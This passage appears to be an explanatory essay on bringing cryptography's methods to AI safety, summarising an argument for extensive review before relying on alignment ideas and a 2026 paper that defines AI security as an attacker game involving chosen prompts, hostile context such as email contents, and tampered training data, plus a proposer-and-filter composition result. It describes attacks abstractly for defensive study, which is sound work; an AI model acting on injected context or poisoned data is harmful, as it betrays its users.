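Dai's title adapts a rule that cryptographers teach programmers, "don't roll your own crypto". He is against relying on an idea for anything important before extensive review has produced a consensus that it is likely to be sound. If that isn't possible in time, he wants researchers to tell company leaders, officials and the public so, and he supports pausing AI development. He isn't against inventing new ideas, and had said so in a footnote before one reader objected that the rule would be bad advice for researchers because somebody has to invent them.

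Review on that scale is slow. The median flaw in cryptography took six years to surface, but AI companies release new models every few months. Waiting was also easier for cryptographers because people could keep using an older cipher in the meantime, whereas alignment has no equivalent that people have tested for decades.

### Security games for AI agents

Some researchers have begun to apply cryptography's methods to AI directly. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, define the security of an AI system with a game. The simplest version works like this:

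1. The challenger trains a model and shows it to the attacker.
2. The attacker chooses a prompt and any accompanying context, such as the contents of an email that the system will read.
3. The model produces a result.
4. The attacker wins if the result is unacceptable.

In the full version, the attacker may also tamper with the training data. A separate rule excludes trivial wins, such as adding the claim that elephants can fly to the training data and then asking the model whether they can.

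AI systems make mistakes even when nobody attacks them, so the attacker gets credit only for extra failures:

Adv = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p)

Here p is the probability of an acceptable result without an attack. If a system gives acceptable results 95% of the time and an attacker can get an unacceptable one 12% of the time, the attacker's advantage is 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07.

Formal work has already shown that one definition is too strict. A definition of privacy for training data requires that an attacker who sees the model can't tell which of two items was in the data. Villa and colleagues prove that a useful model can't meet it. Suppose a model learns from 1,000 labelled pictures of cats and dogs, and someone swaps the labels one picture at a time. Under the definition, no single swap can make a noticeable difference to the model, so 1,000 of them can't make much difference either. The model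 would then be about the same with every label wrong, so it can't have learned to tell cats from dogs. Villa and colleagues think the definition goes too far in treating every item as confidential. They suggest removing private data before training, handling it separately, or forbidding results that reveal it.

The paper also proves a theorem about composition. One model proposes results that meet one requirement, such as being helpful, and another rejects any that fail a second, such as being harmless. If each model is secure for its own requirement, the combination is secure for both. This could let developers analyse a large system in parts, as cryptographers usually do. But if the first model proposes only harmful results, the second will reject them all and the user will get nothing, so the value of the guarantee depends on whether an empty answer is acceptable.

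The main difficulty with the approach is defining what counts as acceptable. The game relies on a rule, φ, that determines from the prompt, the context and the result whether the result is correct, useful and harmless. Villa and colleagues state that nobody can implement φ as a program. They give the example of a user who asks when their next meeting is and is told that it is the one after the current meeting, which is correct but useless. They also let φ depend on the developer's aims, so the answer that elephants can fly is acceptable if the developer wants the model to teach that.

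In the two-message game for encryption, the challenger decides who won by comparing two bits. In Villa and colleagues' game, somebody has to judge whether an answer was good, and two judges may disagree. Their framework lets researchers state precisely what an attacker can do to an AI system and how parts of the system fit together, but whoever supplies φ has to define acceptable behaviour.
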